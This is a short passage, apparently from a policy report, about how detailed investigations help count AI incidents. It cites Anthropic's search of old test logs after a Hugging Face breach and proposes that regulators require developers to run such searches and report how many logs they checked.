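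Detailed investigations can also make incidents easier to count by showing what to look for. Anthropic's search of its old test logs after the Hugging Face breach is an example. A regulator could require every large developer to run a similar search after a serious incident and report how many logs it checked, even if it found nothing.
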